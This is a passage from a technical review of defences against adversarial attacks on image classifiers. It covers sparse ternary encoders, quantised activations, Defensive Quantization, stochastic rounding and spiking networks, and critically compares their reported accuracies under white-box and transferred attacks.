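| From 3ε to 4ε | 24 to 32 | Non-zero | Make it vanish |
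| 4ε or more | 32 or more | Non-zero | Nothing |

The exposed coefficients have absolute values between 2ε‖d‖₁ and 4ε‖d‖₁. A larger β would move this band outwards without narrowing it.

Step 2 exposes further coefficients, because the attacker can also change the ranking. To exchange a kept coefficient aᵢ for a discarded one aⱼ, the attacker has to close the difference between their sizes, which is possible only if

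|aᵢ| − |aⱼ| ≤ ε(‖dᵢ‖₁ + ‖dⱼ‖₁)

For atoms of length 1 with 48 entries, ‖d‖₁ is between 1 and about 6.9, so the right-hand side is between 0.06 and 0.43 at the CIFAR-10 budget. With 500 coefficients, the gap between the 50th and 51st largest is likely to be much smaller. A coefficient well above 4ε‖d‖₁ can therefore be set to zero because it drops out of the top 50, and one that was outside the top 50 for the clean image can enter if it also passes the threshold. The sign of an entry still cannot flip, because the argument about signs does not involve the ranking.

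Dropout is meant to reduce the effect of these changes. If an attacker pushes j new coefficients into a patch's top 50, dropout removes all of them with probability 0.95ʲ, or 60% for j = 10. But it removes the original coefficients at the same rate, so on average the new ones make up the same share of the remaining code as before. Dropout mainly forces the decoder and classifier to learn from codes with most of their entries missing.

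The sign guarantee is much weaker than the complete erasure of Proposition 1, which leaves the classifier's input unchanged. It holds for every image and needs no empty danger zones, but it only prevents an entry from moving by more than one level. An attacker can still change the classifier's answer by changing enough entries from nonzero to zero and others from zero to nonzero. The polarising front end has the same guarantee on both of its datasets, because the band around zero that separates its outer levels is wider than the largest shift the attacker can cause.

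Solving the sparse coding problem separately for each input can prevent an attack from adding non-zero entries to the code. *Revisiting Sparse Convolutional Model for Visual Recognition* (2022) studies a layer that works this way. If the clean code is sparse enough, some technical conditions hold and the penalty λ is proportional to the ℓ2 size of the perturbation, no zero entry becomes non-zero. Non-zero entries can still become zero, and the others can change in value because the layer doesn't round them. The penalty may also have to be large, because changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 size of about 1.74.

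### An attack built on a copy of the network

Because the guarantee is so limited, the defence has to be judged by its results under attack. Bakiskan and colleagues ran PGD for 20 steps with perturbations of up to 8/255. Because the encoder is random, they averaged the gradient over 40 random encodings at each step, a technique called expectation over transformation. On the backward pass, they replaced the rounding with either the identity function or a smooth staircase function.

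They also tried perturbations made on other networks. One set came from an adversarially trained classifier with no encoder. Another came from a copy of their own system with the same dictionary but a decoder trained to reproduce the original image instead of helping the classifier.

| Attack on CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 80.06% |
| White-box, identity as the substitute | 63.72% |
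| White-box, smooth staircase as the substitute | 61.28% |
| Transferred from an adversarially trained classifier | 57.76% |
| Transferred from a copy with a reconstructing decoder | 39.53% |

Even the attack that ignored the encoder did more damage than the white-box attack, which suggests that the substitute gradients pointed the white-box attack in the wrong direction. The 61.28% figure is therefore a poor measure of robustness.

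The attack on the copy avoids computing a gradient through the encoder and decoder by treating the pair as the identity, since the copy's decoder returns something close to the original image. It computes the classifier's gradient at the reconstructed image and applies it directly to the pixels. This method fails against the actual defence, leaving accuracy at 79.48%, because that decoder's output does not resemble the image. Against the copy, it cuts accuracy from 80.03% to 30.01%, and many of the resulting perturbations also fool the original defence.

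Bakiskan and colleagues suggest that an attack succeeds by changing which coefficients are in the top 50, and that a faithful representation of the input is a better guide to making such changes than one shaped for classification. In their estimates, the share of patches with at least one new coefficient in the top 50 was higher under the transferred perturbations than under the white-box ones.

Bakiskan, Cekic and colleagues also trained the same ResNet-32 design adversarially and attacked it with PGD, using 100 steps from each of 50 starting points. The network trained on PGD images scored 79.41% on clean images and 42.05% under attack. A variant that needs less computation, because it trains on one-step attacks with a random start, scored 80.86% and 42.42%. TRADES, a form of adversarial training whose loss balances clean against robust accuracy, scored 75.17% and 45.79%. All three were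 more robust than the sparse code, and two came within a point of its clean accuracy or exceeded it. The 2020 preprint calls the defence competitive with adversarial training. The published version, *A Neuro-Inspired Autoencoding Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, describes its CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack as "a little worse".

The attacks took similar amounts of computation, since one backward pass through the sparse encoder, its decoder and the classifier takes 5.4 times as much as one through the classifier alone. Strengthening the transfer attack lowered accuracy only slightly, to 38.93% with 100 steps instead of 20 and to 39.38% with ten restarts. This particular attack was therefore close to its limit, but the white-box score had been more than 20 points too high until Bakiskan and colleagues tried an attack of a different design. Perturbations also tend to weaken when transferred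 to another network. Since accuracy on the copy was 30.01%, a better attack on the original might lower its accuracy below 39%.

### What rounding contributed

Bakiskan and colleagues removed one part of the encoder at a time, retrained the decoder and classifier, and repeated the attacks. For the transfer column, they made perturbations on several copies of the model with different parts removed, and reported the results for the most damaging set.

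| Encoder | Clean | White-box | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 80.06% | 61.28% | 39.53% |
| Without thresholds and rounding | 81.68% | 38.48% | 37.95% |
| Without dropout | 76.93% | 76.61% | 34.68% |
| Without keeping only the largest 50 | 65.72% | 23.35% | 29.95% |

Thresholds and rounding added 23 points against the white-box attack but less than two against the transferred perturbations. If they had removed much of the perturbation, they should have helped against both. Most of the 23 points probably arose because they made the attack's gradients less useful. Consistent with this, the two attacks give almost the same score without rounding. The most damaging perturbations for the complete encoder came from a copy without rounding.

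Without dropout, the white-box attack lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points, from 76.93% to 76.61%, while transferred perturbations lowered it by 42 points. Anyone who ran only the white-box attack would have concluded that dropout made the network less robust and that the version without it was almost perfectly defended.

Judged by the lowest score in each row, removing the selection of the 50 largest coefficients did the most harm. Accuracy under attack fell by 16 points, partly because clean accuracy fell by 14. Most of the protection therefore seems to come from the dictionary and the selection, and a little from the ternary levels.

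Randomness was not essential either. What mattered more was the expected number of coefficients that survive, 2.5 per patch in the main design:

| Coefficients kept | Dropout | Clean | White-box | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95% | 80.06% | 61.28% | 39.53% |
| 10 | 75% | 84.78% | 64.14% | 36.40% |
| 5 | 50% | 85.26% | 67.70% | 38.63% |
| 1 | None | 81.48% | 65.82% | 39.42% |

Describing each patch by only its strongest atom, without randomness, gave nearly the same robustness as the main design and slightly better clean accuracy. Randomness made a larger difference when the decoder learned to reconstruct the image. The lowest score in that version was 30.01% with the main settings and 19.64% with one coefficient and no dropout.

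Bakiskan and colleagues tested three simpler systems that each share one feature with the encoder: an autoencoder that keeps 50 of 500 channels but learns its filters from labels, a classifier with a widened first layer and 95% dropout, and a Gaussian blur as strong as the encoder's. White-box attacks reduced the accuracy of all three to less than 0.1%, so sparsity, dropout or blurring alone does not explain the 38% accuracy that the sparse code keeps without rounding.

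### Larger photographs

Bakiskan and colleagues also tested on Imagenette, using 160 × 160 pixel images, 8 × 8 patches, 1,000 atoms and a larger classifier, EfficientNet-B0.

| Budget | No defence | PGD adversarial training | TRADES | Sparse ternary code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 89.35% | 80.97% | 80.08% | 79.36% |
| 2/255 | 11.44% | 75.31% | 75.67% | 76.03% |
| 4/255 | 0.28% | 68.81% | 70.75% | 72.81% |
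| 8/255 | 0.00% | 53.32% | 59.46% | 65.45% |

Here the order is reversed, and the sparse code's lead over TRADES grows from less than half a point at 2/255 to six points at 8/255. The sparse code was again scored under transferred perturbations, the most damaging attack that Bakiskan and colleagues found, while the adversarially trained networks were tested with 20-step PGD from one starting point.

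They point out that the small training set of 9,469 images may have limited adversarial training. The sparse code may suffer less from this shortage because it learns its dictionary from patches, and each image supplies 38 × 38 = 1,444 of them. The result is promising, but it rests on an attack they developed for CIFAR-10, and an attack aimed at the larger system's weak points could lower the score.

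### An encoder without dropout

The group also built a simpler version whose encoder, as Bakiskan describes it, leaves out the random step, keeps the largest coefficients of each patch and rounds them as before. The system then always gives the same output for a given image, so the attacker no longer has to average over random encodings.

*Sparse Coding Frontend for Robust Neural Networks* (2021) tested the group's sparse coding defence on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks. An ℓ1 attack has a limit on the sum of its absolute pixel changes. The paper presents the results as a sign that a front end trained only on clean images could become a general-purpose defence.

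The designers set the thresholds with ℓ∞ attacks in mind, but the argument about signs carries over. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget δ can shift a coefficient by at most δ‖d‖₂, which is δ because every atom has length 1. With the thresholds of the 2020 encoder, reversing a sign takes a shift of at least

2βε‖d‖₁ = 6 · (8/255) · ‖d‖₁ ≈ 0.19‖d‖₁

For an atom with ‖d‖₁ = 4 this is 0.75, so an attacker with a smaller ℓ2 budget could not reverse that atom's sign even by concentrating the whole perturbation on one patch. As before, a much smaller perturbation can change entries to or from zero.

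The group also adapted its attacks to the new design. A coefficient just outside the kept set has no effect on the output, so an attacker following the ordinary gradient has no reason to promote it. Bakiskan therefore also let gradients pass through more coefficients than the encoder keeps. The tests included gradient-free attacks and perturbations transferred from several other networks, and confirmed that accuracy falls to zero once the budget is large enough. This evaluation was more thorough than that of the polarising front end, though the designers still carried it out themselves.

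### Sparse codes without rounding

Bakiskan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that one drastic encoding step loses too much of the image, and proposed spreading the encoding over several layers. Cekic, Bakiskan and Madhow (2022) did this without a dictionary or rounding in *Neuro-Inspired Deep Neural Networks with Sparse, Strong Activations*, by changing the first six blocks of VGG-16, a standard image network. In each of these blocks, strong activations suppress weak ones, and a threshold then keeps the largest 20% at their exact values and sets the others to zero. An added term in the training loss rewards large activations in a few neurons and penalises activations in the others.

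The network's accuracy was 87.3% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 21.5% under attack at 2/255, compared with 92.5% and 10.4% for an ordinary VGG-16. Without the thresholds, its accuracy under attack was 3.7%. The attacks included AutoAttack. Cekic and colleagues found that gradient-free attacks did not lower accuracy further, which they take as evidence against gradient masking. The improvement is real but small, and the perturbation budget was a quarter of the usual 8/255.

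*LCANets* (Teti and colleagues, 2022) tests whether sparse coding by itself protects an image network. It puts a sparse coding layer at the front of the network, where neurons compete until a few represent the input. Their outputs keep continuous values. Teti and colleagues describe their attacks as the first with full knowledge of such a layer, and report that, contrary to earlier hypotheses, sparse coding layers are "not very robust to white-box attacks". The Santa Barbara group had already attacked its own encoder with full knowledge in 2020, but that encoder takes only its dictionary from sparse coding and does not solve for the sparse code.

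The finding agrees with the ablation by the ternary encoder's designers, in which the unrounded code lost more than half of its clean accuracy under attack. However, it does not cover the ternary encoder itself, and only the designers have published scores for that encoder. Teti and colleagues found the sparse layer more useful when placed in front of adversarially trained networks, which it made significantly more robust. *LCANets++* (2023), a follow-up on audio classification, builds several such layers into the network and reports fewer errors on perturbed and attacked inputs.

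## Quantised activations inside deep networks

Polarising filters and sparse ternary codes round an image once, near the input, whereas networks compressed for phones and other small devices usually round after nearly every layer. Two groups tried using this repeated rounding as a defence. Rakin and colleagues reported in 2018 that it raised accuracy under attack by up to 31 percentage points, but Lin and colleagues found in 2019 that it makes an ordinary network easier to attack.

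### One rounded layer after another

An attacker can move a normalised activation in the first layer by at most ε. The limit in the second layer depends on whether any first-layer neuron changed level. If none did, the second layer and every layer after it receive exactly the same input as they would without the attack. Any first-layer neuron that did change moved by at least one full level.

Let Δ be the distance between neighbouring levels. For a given second-layer neuron, let q be the share of its total absolute weight that falls on inputs that changed by one level. Its normalised activation then moves by at most

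qΔ

Suppose a second-layer neuron averages 100 inputs whose levels are 1 apart, and the attacker shifts three of them by one level. The average moves by at most 0.03, and the second layer's rounding removes the change if the nearest threshold is further away than that. Rounding in a later layer can therefore remove changes that an earlier layer did not. If the attacker shifts 30 inputs, the average can move by 0.3, and many more second-layer neurons may cross a threshold.

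A deep quantised network can damp or amplify errors. The perturbation budget fixes the width of the danger zones around the quantisation thresholds only in the first layer, while in later layers their width depends on how many neurons the attacker has already switched.

### Thresholds learned during adversarial training

The fixed quantiser of Rakin and colleagues passes a layer's sums through tanh, an S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1. It then divides the results by the largest absolute value in the layer and rounds them to 2ⁿ evenly spaced levels. With four levels, the thresholds are at −2/3, 0 and 2/3 of that largest value.

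This design has two weaknesses as a way of erasing perturbations. First, an even number of evenly spaced levels always puts a threshold at zero, and first-layer activations in ordinary networks tend to cluster there. A ternary activation instead has zero in the middle of a range where small perturbations are erased. Second, the division lets an attacker shift all the non-zero thresholds in a layer at once by changing the layer's largest activation.

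The second method, dynamic quantised activation, learns the 2ⁿ − 1 thresholds t₁, t₂, … together with the weights during adversarial training.

In the 2-bit version, the thresholds t₁ and t₃ also serve as output levels. The output is −1 for inputs below t₁, t₁ for inputs between t₁ and t₂, t₃ for inputs between t₂ and t₃, and +1 for inputs above t₃.

Rakin and colleagues tested both methods on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, using a perturbation budget of 0.031 and seven PGD steps. Every network in the table was adversarially trained, including the one without rounding.

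| Activations | Fixed, clean | Fixed, FGSM | Fixed, PGD | Learned, clean | Learned, FGSM | Learned, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-bit | 81.43% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 83.16% | 76.09% | 77.62% |
| 2-bit | 82.33% | 71.8% | 70.51% | 85.76% | 76.37% | 79.83% |
| 3-bit | 84.14% | 73.18% | 63.23% | 84.17% | 74.51% | 75.01% |

The network without rounding scored 87.59% on clean images, 58.16% under FGSM and 48.70% under PGD. On MNIST, 2-bit activations with learned thresholds raised accuracy from 94.04% to 98.75% under 40-step PGD with a budget of 0.3.

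The 79.83% figure exceeds the 75.28% reached by the most robust of the 98 adversarially trained networks that Bunzel surveyed in 2026, but several of Rakin and colleagues' own results suggest that it is too high. With learned thresholds, one-step FGSM did more damage than seven-step PGD at every bit-width, although PGD should be the stronger attack. ZOO, an attack that estimates gradients from the network's output scores, succeeded on 81.75% of images without rounding and on none with it. Rakin and colleagues say that rounding kept ZOO from approximating the gradient, yet they count ZOO's failure as a successful defence.

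Adversarial images made on a separate, unrounded VGG-16 reduced the defended networks' accuracy to 49.18% with 1-bit activations, 60.46% with 2-bit and 60.85% with 3-bit. The 1-bit figure is almost the same as the 48.70% of the network without rounding. An attacker who knew the network in full could use these images too, so the true robust accuracy must be well below the white-box scores of 75% to 80%.

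Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 2-bit activations. They added a network that rounds the output of a ReLU6, a ReLU capped at 6. The transferred images came from a VGG-16 they had also trained adversarially.

| Adversarially trained ResNet-18 | Clean | White-box PGD | Transferred PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rounding | 83.47% | 50.51% | 65.58% |
| 2-bit, tanh | 81.60% | 71.03% | 61.57% |
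| 2-bit, ReLU6 | 78.97% | 48.90% | 59.44% |

The tanh network was more accurate under the white-box attack than under the transferred one, which is a sign of gradient masking. Against transferred images, it was less accurate than the network without rounding. The ReLU6 network showed neither masking nor any gain in robustness, so Lin and colleagues attribute most of the effect to tanh. The slope of tanh is 1 at zero but only about 0.01 at an input of 3. Backpropagation multiplies these slopes across layers, so the attacker's gradient can almost vanish even when the attack replaces the rounding with the identity.

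### How a perturbation grows between layers

To follow a perturbation through a network, Lin and colleagues compared each layer's activations A for a clean image with its activations A′ for the attacked copy:

D = ‖A − A′‖₂ / ‖A‖₂

In VGG-16, this relative distance increased with depth, and it increased more steeply in networks with fewer bits. They call this error amplification.

Batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's sums to a standard spread, can cause some of the growth. In the earlier example, averaging 5 × 5 independent pixels gave a spread of 0.05, and an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can shift that average by 0.031. Rescaling the spread to 1 increases the shift to about 0.63, twenty times the budget. In photographs, neighbouring pixels are similar, so the growth would be smaller for this averaging filter and larger for one that subtracts neighbouring pixels.

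Rounding can fail to remove a perturbation that has grown through earlier layers. Suppose a perturbation of 0.03 doubles at each layer, and a layer rounds its activations to levels 0.25 apart. An activation exactly on a level is 0.125 from the threshold on either side. The table shows the effect of rounding at one layer if no earlier layer has rounded its activations.

| Layer | Shift before rounding | Change after rounding, for an activation on a level | Share of evenly spread activations that change level |
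|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0 | 24% |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0 | 48% |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 96% |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 100% |

Up to the second layer, rounding removes the perturbation from activations far from a rounding threshold. By the fourth layer, the perturbation is larger than the rounding step, so every activation changes level.

Rounding at every layer can either remove a perturbation or amplify it. For example, a perturbation might shift first-layer activations by 0.06. If they are all more than 0.06 from a threshold, rounding removes the shift completely. But if an activation is 0.05 below a threshold, an upward shift makes it jump by 0.25, and the second layer doubles that to 0.5. Without rounding, the shift at the second layer would have been 0.12.

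Lin and colleagues' accuracy figures fit this account. Rounding to five bits barely lowered accuracy on clean images, but under FGSM at 8/255 it lowered accuracy by 25.3 points in VGG-16 and by 9.2 points in a 28-layer Wide ResNet.

### Limiting how far each layer can stretch a change

Their remedy, Defensive Quantization, keeps the perturbation small enough for rounding to remove. A layer's Lipschitz constant is its largest stretching factor, the smallest k for which

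‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₂ ≤ k‖x − x′‖₂

holds for every pair of inputs. The factors of successive layers multiply, so ten layers that each stretch by up to 2 could stretch a change by up to 1,024. If every factor is at most 1, the change cannot grow. In the worked example the shift would stay at 0.03, and rounding would change the level of 12% of evenly spread activations at each layer instead of nearly all of them by the third.

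For a layer with weight matrix W, the factor is the largest singular value of W. Computing it repeatedly during training is expensive, so Lin and colleagues add a penalty that pulls all the singular values towards 1:

L = L_CE + (β/2) · [sum over layers of ‖WᵀW − I‖²]

Here I is the identity matrix. The table gives results for the Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 under FGSM at 8/255, with β = 0.001 where the penalty applies.

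| | No rounding | 1 bit | 2 bits | 3 bits | 4 bits | 5 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, clean | 94.8% | 42.0% | 84.9% | 92.8% | 93.9% | 94.7% |
| Ordinary, attacked | 39.3% | 9.0% | 8.5% | 14.1% | 19.0% | 30.2% |
| With penalty, clean | 95.9% | 95.8% | 95.6% | 95.6% | 95.8% | 95.8% |
| With penalty, attacked | 49.1% | 51.3% | 50.4% | 51.3% | 49.8% | 51.8% |

The penalty removed the harm that rounding had done. It also made low-bit networks much more accurate on clean images. Lin and colleagues attribute this gain to a narrower range of activations, which fits the available levels better. Rounding contributed little to robustness. The penalty alone raised accuracy under attack by 9.8 points, and rounding added at most another 2.7.

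FGSM is a weak test, but Lin and colleagues also used ten-step PGD at the same budget and adversarial images transferred from a separately trained VGG-16. In these tests, Defensive Quantization used 1-bit activations with β = 0.002.

| CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Transferred PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.8% | 39% | 1% | 64% |
| Ordinary training with Defensive Quantization | 95.9% | 53% | 4% | 50% |
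| PGD adversarial training | 86.6% | 46% | 44% | 83% |
| PGD adversarial training with Defensive Quantization | 87.5% | 53% | 50% | 86% |

Without adversarial training, the defence collapsed under PGD. It also did worse than the ordinary network against transferred PGD images, although Lin and colleagues describe its gains against transferred attacks as consistent. Combined with adversarial training, it added six points under PGD. These runs changed the penalty and the rounding together, so they do not show how much of that gain came from rounding.

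The argument from stretching factors also has gaps. An arbitrarily small change in input can cause a full jump in a step function's output, so the function has no finite Lipschitz constant and the bound covers only the layers between the rounding steps. For convolutions, the penalty acts on a matrix of filter weights. Each pixel belongs to up to nine overlapping 3 × 3 patches, so a layer whose matrix has factor 1 can still stretch an image by a factor of up to 3.

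Moreover, the bound uses the ℓ2 norm, while the attacker's budget limits each pixel separately. A 3 × 3 filter on a colour image has 27 weights. If they are equal in size and ‖w‖₂ = 1, an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can shift the filter's sum by

√27 · 8/255 ≈ 0.16

or about five times the budget, even though the filter does not stretch anything in the ℓ2 sense.

### Whether low precision helps

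The review *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (2023) found that quantisation without adversarial training improved robustness in some studies and reduced it in others. Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate weight quantisation from activation quantisation, and small perturbation budgets from large ones.

Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019), in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, trained CIFAR-10 networks with quantised weights, either alone or together with quantised activations. They attacked the networks with FGSM, BIM and SPSA under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03, and with Carlini–Wagner and ZOO, which search for a small ℓ2 change. SPSA and ZOO use only the network's outputs.

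| Attack | No rounding | 1-bit weights | 1-bit weights and activations | 2-bit weights and activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 88% | 79% | 87% |
| FGSM | 12% | 11% | 66% | 19% |
| BIM | 7% | 7% | 66% | 6% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 3% | 5% | 11% | 6% |
| SPSA | 0% | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| ZOO | 0% | 0% | 56% | 83% |

Rounding only the weights made almost no difference, as expected. Rounding the activations as well changed the results a great deal, but mostly by disrupting particular attacks. ZOO failed on 83% of images against the 2-bit network, while SPSA succeeded on every image. ZOO changes one pixel at a time slightly and measures how the network's output responds. The slope it measures is zero if no activation crosses a rounding threshold and enormous if one does. ZOO's complete failure against Rakin and colleagues' networks is therefore also weak evidence of robustness.

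Attack strength explains another part of the disagreement. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization on Adversarial Robustness* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of producing a quantised ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10. Under 20-step PGD with perturbations of up to 1/255, 2-bit activations raised accuracy by 33.47 points compared with no rounding, while 2-bit weights raised it by 7.31. At 8/255, networks without adversarial training were at most 0.02% accurate at every precision.

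*Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) reports a similar pattern for ResNet-34 on ImageNet under FGSM, a variant of FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack. The 2-bit and 4-bit networks kept more of their accuracy than the 32-bit network at small perturbation budgets, but lost it faster as the budget grew. Low precision gave little protection against adversarial patches, which change a small region of the image by a large amount. Rounding is unlikely to absorb changes that large.

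Adversarial training makes the networks robust at the usual perturbation budget, and the number of bits then matters much less. Li and colleagues trained the networks in the table below with PGD and rounded their weights and activations to the same precision. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under attack at 8/255.

| Precision | Random starting weights | Starting weights from ordinary training | Starting weights from adversarial training |
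|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 72.17% / 45.83% | 64.95% / 50.29% | 76.18% / 48.48% |
| 6 bits | 74.04% / 46.48% | 67.51% / 37.14% | 77.62% / 47.57% |
| 8 bits | 74.41% / 46.79% | 67.23% / 36.89% | 77.41% / 47.36% |
| No rounding | 76.30% / 46.83% | 70.65% / 41.25% | 77.46% / 46.34% |

4-bit rounding lowered accuracy under attack by one point when training started from random weights, and raised it by two when training started from an adversarially trained network. The nine-point gain in the middle column came with a clean accuracy of only 65%, and the scores in that column do not change steadily with precision. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned an adversarially trained network on clean images during quantisation, its accuracy under attack fell to about 0.1%. Whether training includes attacks therefore matters far more than the number of bits.

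Some results do not fit this pattern. Gorsline, Smith and Merkel (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks*, rounded only the weights of a small MNIST network and attacked it with FGSM. Higher precision improved robustness below a perturbation budget of 0.01, which they call the critical attack strength, and reduced it above that budget. Lin and colleagues found the reverse for activations on CIFAR-10, where rounding reduced robustness at the larger budgets. Gorsline and colleagues argue that coarse weights prevent a network's decision boundaries from lying close to the data. In their geometric model, each extra bit halves the average distance from an image to the nearest boundary. They used only a one-step attack and mention gradient masking as a possible reason for differences between activation functions, so the MNIST result may not hold under a stronger attack.

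Studies also differ in what they count as robustness. *On Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks Against Direct Attacks* (2024) rounded weights and activations to the same precision and tried five attacks, some of which need no gradients. Several still succeeded on most images but needed larger distortions than on unrounded networks, which the paper counts as a degree of robustness. Rakin and colleagues had seen the same in networks without adversarial training. The Carlini–Wagner attack always succeeded, but the average ℓ2 size of its perturbations rose from 0.12 without rounding to 0.55 with 1-bit activations. A larger distortion may mean that the nearest adversarial image is further away, or that misleading gradients kept the attack from finding a nearer one.

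Quantisation can change many of a network's decisions while barely changing its clean accuracy. *Boundary-Aware Quantization* (Kiselev, 2026) compared quantised classifiers with their unrounded originals, without attacking either. On CIFAR-10, rounding the weights to six bits lowered accuracy by only 0.29 percentage points but changed 5.3% of the decisions on test images. It changed 24.5% of the decisions on images close to a decision boundary. Two networks with nearly equal accuracy can therefore be vulnerable on different images, which may help to explain why Bernhard and colleagues found that adversarial images transferred poorly between precisions.

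### Rounding at random

A fixed threshold gives an attacker a target. Stochastic quantisation removes it by choosing between nearby levels at random. In the simplest version, a value v between levels b₀ and b₁ becomes b₁ with probability

(v − b₀)/(b₁ − b₀)

and b₀ otherwise. A value of 0.30 between levels 0 and 1 becomes 1 in 30% of draws. If an attacker raises it to 0.33, it becomes 1 in 33% of draws, so the average output rises by 0.03, exactly as much as the input. *Controllable Stochastic Quantization Encoding for Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks* (2026), which applies the technique to images entering a spiking network, makes the same point: the expected change in the encoded image equals the perturbation. It suggests that the added randomness may still weaken the perturbation's effect. Random rounding of this kind thus hides a perturbation in noise but does not erase it.

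Farkya, Raghavan and Ziskind (2023), in *Improving the Robustness of Quantized Deep Neural Networks to White-Box Attacks*, built a defence on this idea. Their quantiser has 16 levels and can also pick levels further away than the nearest two. It rounds both the image and the features that the network extracts from it. The system draws 16 random versions and combines their answers, so a single network acts as an ensemble. Training minimises

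L_class + β · I + μ · (spacing between feature levels)

where I is the mutual information between the rounded image and the rounded features. Penalising it is meant to make the ensemble's members differ. The last term keeps the levels close together, because widely spaced levels would make the random noise larger. Training uses no adversarial images.

On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, clean accuracy fell from 91.73% to 85.93%. Under PGD with a budget of 0.02 (about 5/255), accuracy rose from 7.81% to 53.13%. Randomly rounding the image alone gave 48.96%, so about four points came from rounding the features and training with the extra terms.

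The attacker in these tests could pass gradients through the random rounding and average them over 16 draws. With a single draw, the attack left accuracy at 70.1%, and Farkya and colleagues found that accuracy fell steadily as they allowed more draws. The 53.13% is therefore an upper limit on accuracy under attack, and an attacker who used more than 16 draws might reduce accuracy further.

At a larger budget, PGD reduced accuracy to 24.79%. Farkya and colleagues give that budget as 10/255 in their text and as 0.1, about 25/255, in their table. If the table is right, one-step FGSM at the same budget reduced accuracy further, to 20.12%, so the PGD attack cannot have been working well. They compared their method with Defensive Quantization only under FGSM at 8/255, on a Wide ResNet. The two methods were nearly equal under attack, at 50.1% and 49.8%, but Defensive Quantization was six percentage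 points more accurate on clean images.

### Distance from the thresholds

None of these papers checks whether clean activations stay out of the danger zones, as Proposition 1 requires. Rakin and colleagues choose thresholds that lower the loss under attack, and show how often the first layer uses each output level for a single image patch, but an activation at a frequently used level can still be right next to a threshold. Lin and colleagues measure how far activations move under a particular attack, but not how far they were from the nearest threshold to begin with. In Farkya and colleagues' defence, even a tiny change to a value alters its probabilities, so no clean value is safe in the sense of the proposition. Their last penalty term also narrows the gaps between levels.

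For the first layer, such a check would take only one pass over the clean images to count the activations within ε of a threshold, in normalised units. A layer with 64 filters on a 32 × 32 image has 65,536 activations. If only 0.1% of them were in danger zones, an attacker would still have about 66 neurons per image to try to switch, so the count would measure leakage in most networks but rarely rule it out.

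## Keeping spiking neurons away from their firing threshold

The polarising front end keeps activations away from thresholds in one layer. Researchers have tried to do the same in every layer of spiking neural networks. A spiking neuron sums its weighted inputs over several time steps into a running total called the membrane potential. When the potential reaches a threshold, the neuron emits 1 (a spike) and resets the potential. Otherwise it emits 0, so its activation is binary at every step. Engineers value these networks mainly because neurons that emit 0 save energy on suitable chips.

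### A binary neuron with several thresholds

In the networks of Wang and colleagues, the membrane potential at step t is

V[t] = τ · U[t − 1] + (weighted input at step t)

Here U[t − 1] is the potential left over from the previous step, which is 0 if the neuron has just fired. The neuron keeps a share τ = 0.5 of it, fires at a threshold of 1, and runs for four steps. Under direct encoding, the most common arrangement, the network receives the same image at every step. A first-layer neuron with a constant weighted sum a then has five possible outputs:

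| Weighted sum a | Steps at which the neuron fires |
|---|---|
| 1 or more | 1, 2, 3 and 4 |
| 0.667 to 1 | 2 and 4 |
| 0.571 to 0.667 | 3 |
| 0.533 to 0.571 | 4 |
| Below 0.533 | None |

Over the four steps, the neuron therefore acts like a quantised activation with four thresholds, some of them close together. If ‖w‖₁ = 1, an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can lower a sum from 0.6 to 0.569, which delays the spike from step 3 to step 4.

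The attacker's shift accumulates along with the potential. As long as no spike has changed, it is at most

ε‖w‖₁ · (1 + τ + τ² + … + τᵗ⁻¹)

With τ = 0.5, the shift in membrane potential stays below 2ε‖w‖₁. If every clean potential in the first layer is at least that far from the threshold at every step, the perturbation changes no spikes, which extends Proposition 1 to neurons with memory. With τ = 1, the potential does not leak, so the required distance grows to 8ε‖w‖₁ after eight steps.

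Spiking networks rely on gradient substitution both in training and in attacks. The substitute, called a surrogate gradient, is a curve with its peak at the threshold, often a triangle:

h(V) = max(γ − |V − V_th|, 0) / γ²

Potentials further than γ from the threshold V_th pass back no gradient. A penalty that moves potentials away from the threshold therefore also removes gradients that an attack would use.

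### Two arguments about neurons near the threshold

Wang and colleagues give two reasons why these neurons carry most of the vulnerability. One concerns the size of the gradient. Expanding the network's output f in a Taylor series, they bound the squared change in output by

ε²‖J‖₂² + higher-order terms

where J contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the pixels. Surrogate gradients are largest near the threshold, so more neurons there make J larger.

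This derivation assumes a smooth network, but the true derivatives of a spiking network are zero almost everywhere. A matrix built from surrogate gradients describes the gradients available to an attack, but it doesn't measure how far the output can jump. The derivation also assumes that the perturbation's ℓ2 length is at most ε. On a CIFAR-10 image, a perturbation with an ℓ∞ bound of ε can have an ℓ2 length of √3,072 ε, or about 55ε.

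Their other reason is that neurons near the threshold are the easiest to switch. If random noise with standard deviation σ disturbs a potential, the neuron's output changes with probability

Φ(−|V − V_th| / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At a distance of one σ the probability is 16%, and at three σ it is 0.1%. An attacker chooses the shift instead of drawing it at random, but distance from the threshold protects the neuron in both cases.

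Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *MPD-SGR*, turn the second reason into a bound based on margins, and Wang and colleagues give nearly the same one. A firing pattern lists which neurons fire at which steps. Both papers treat the network as a linear map within the region of images that share a pattern, f(x) = W_P x + b_P, and bound the squared change in output by

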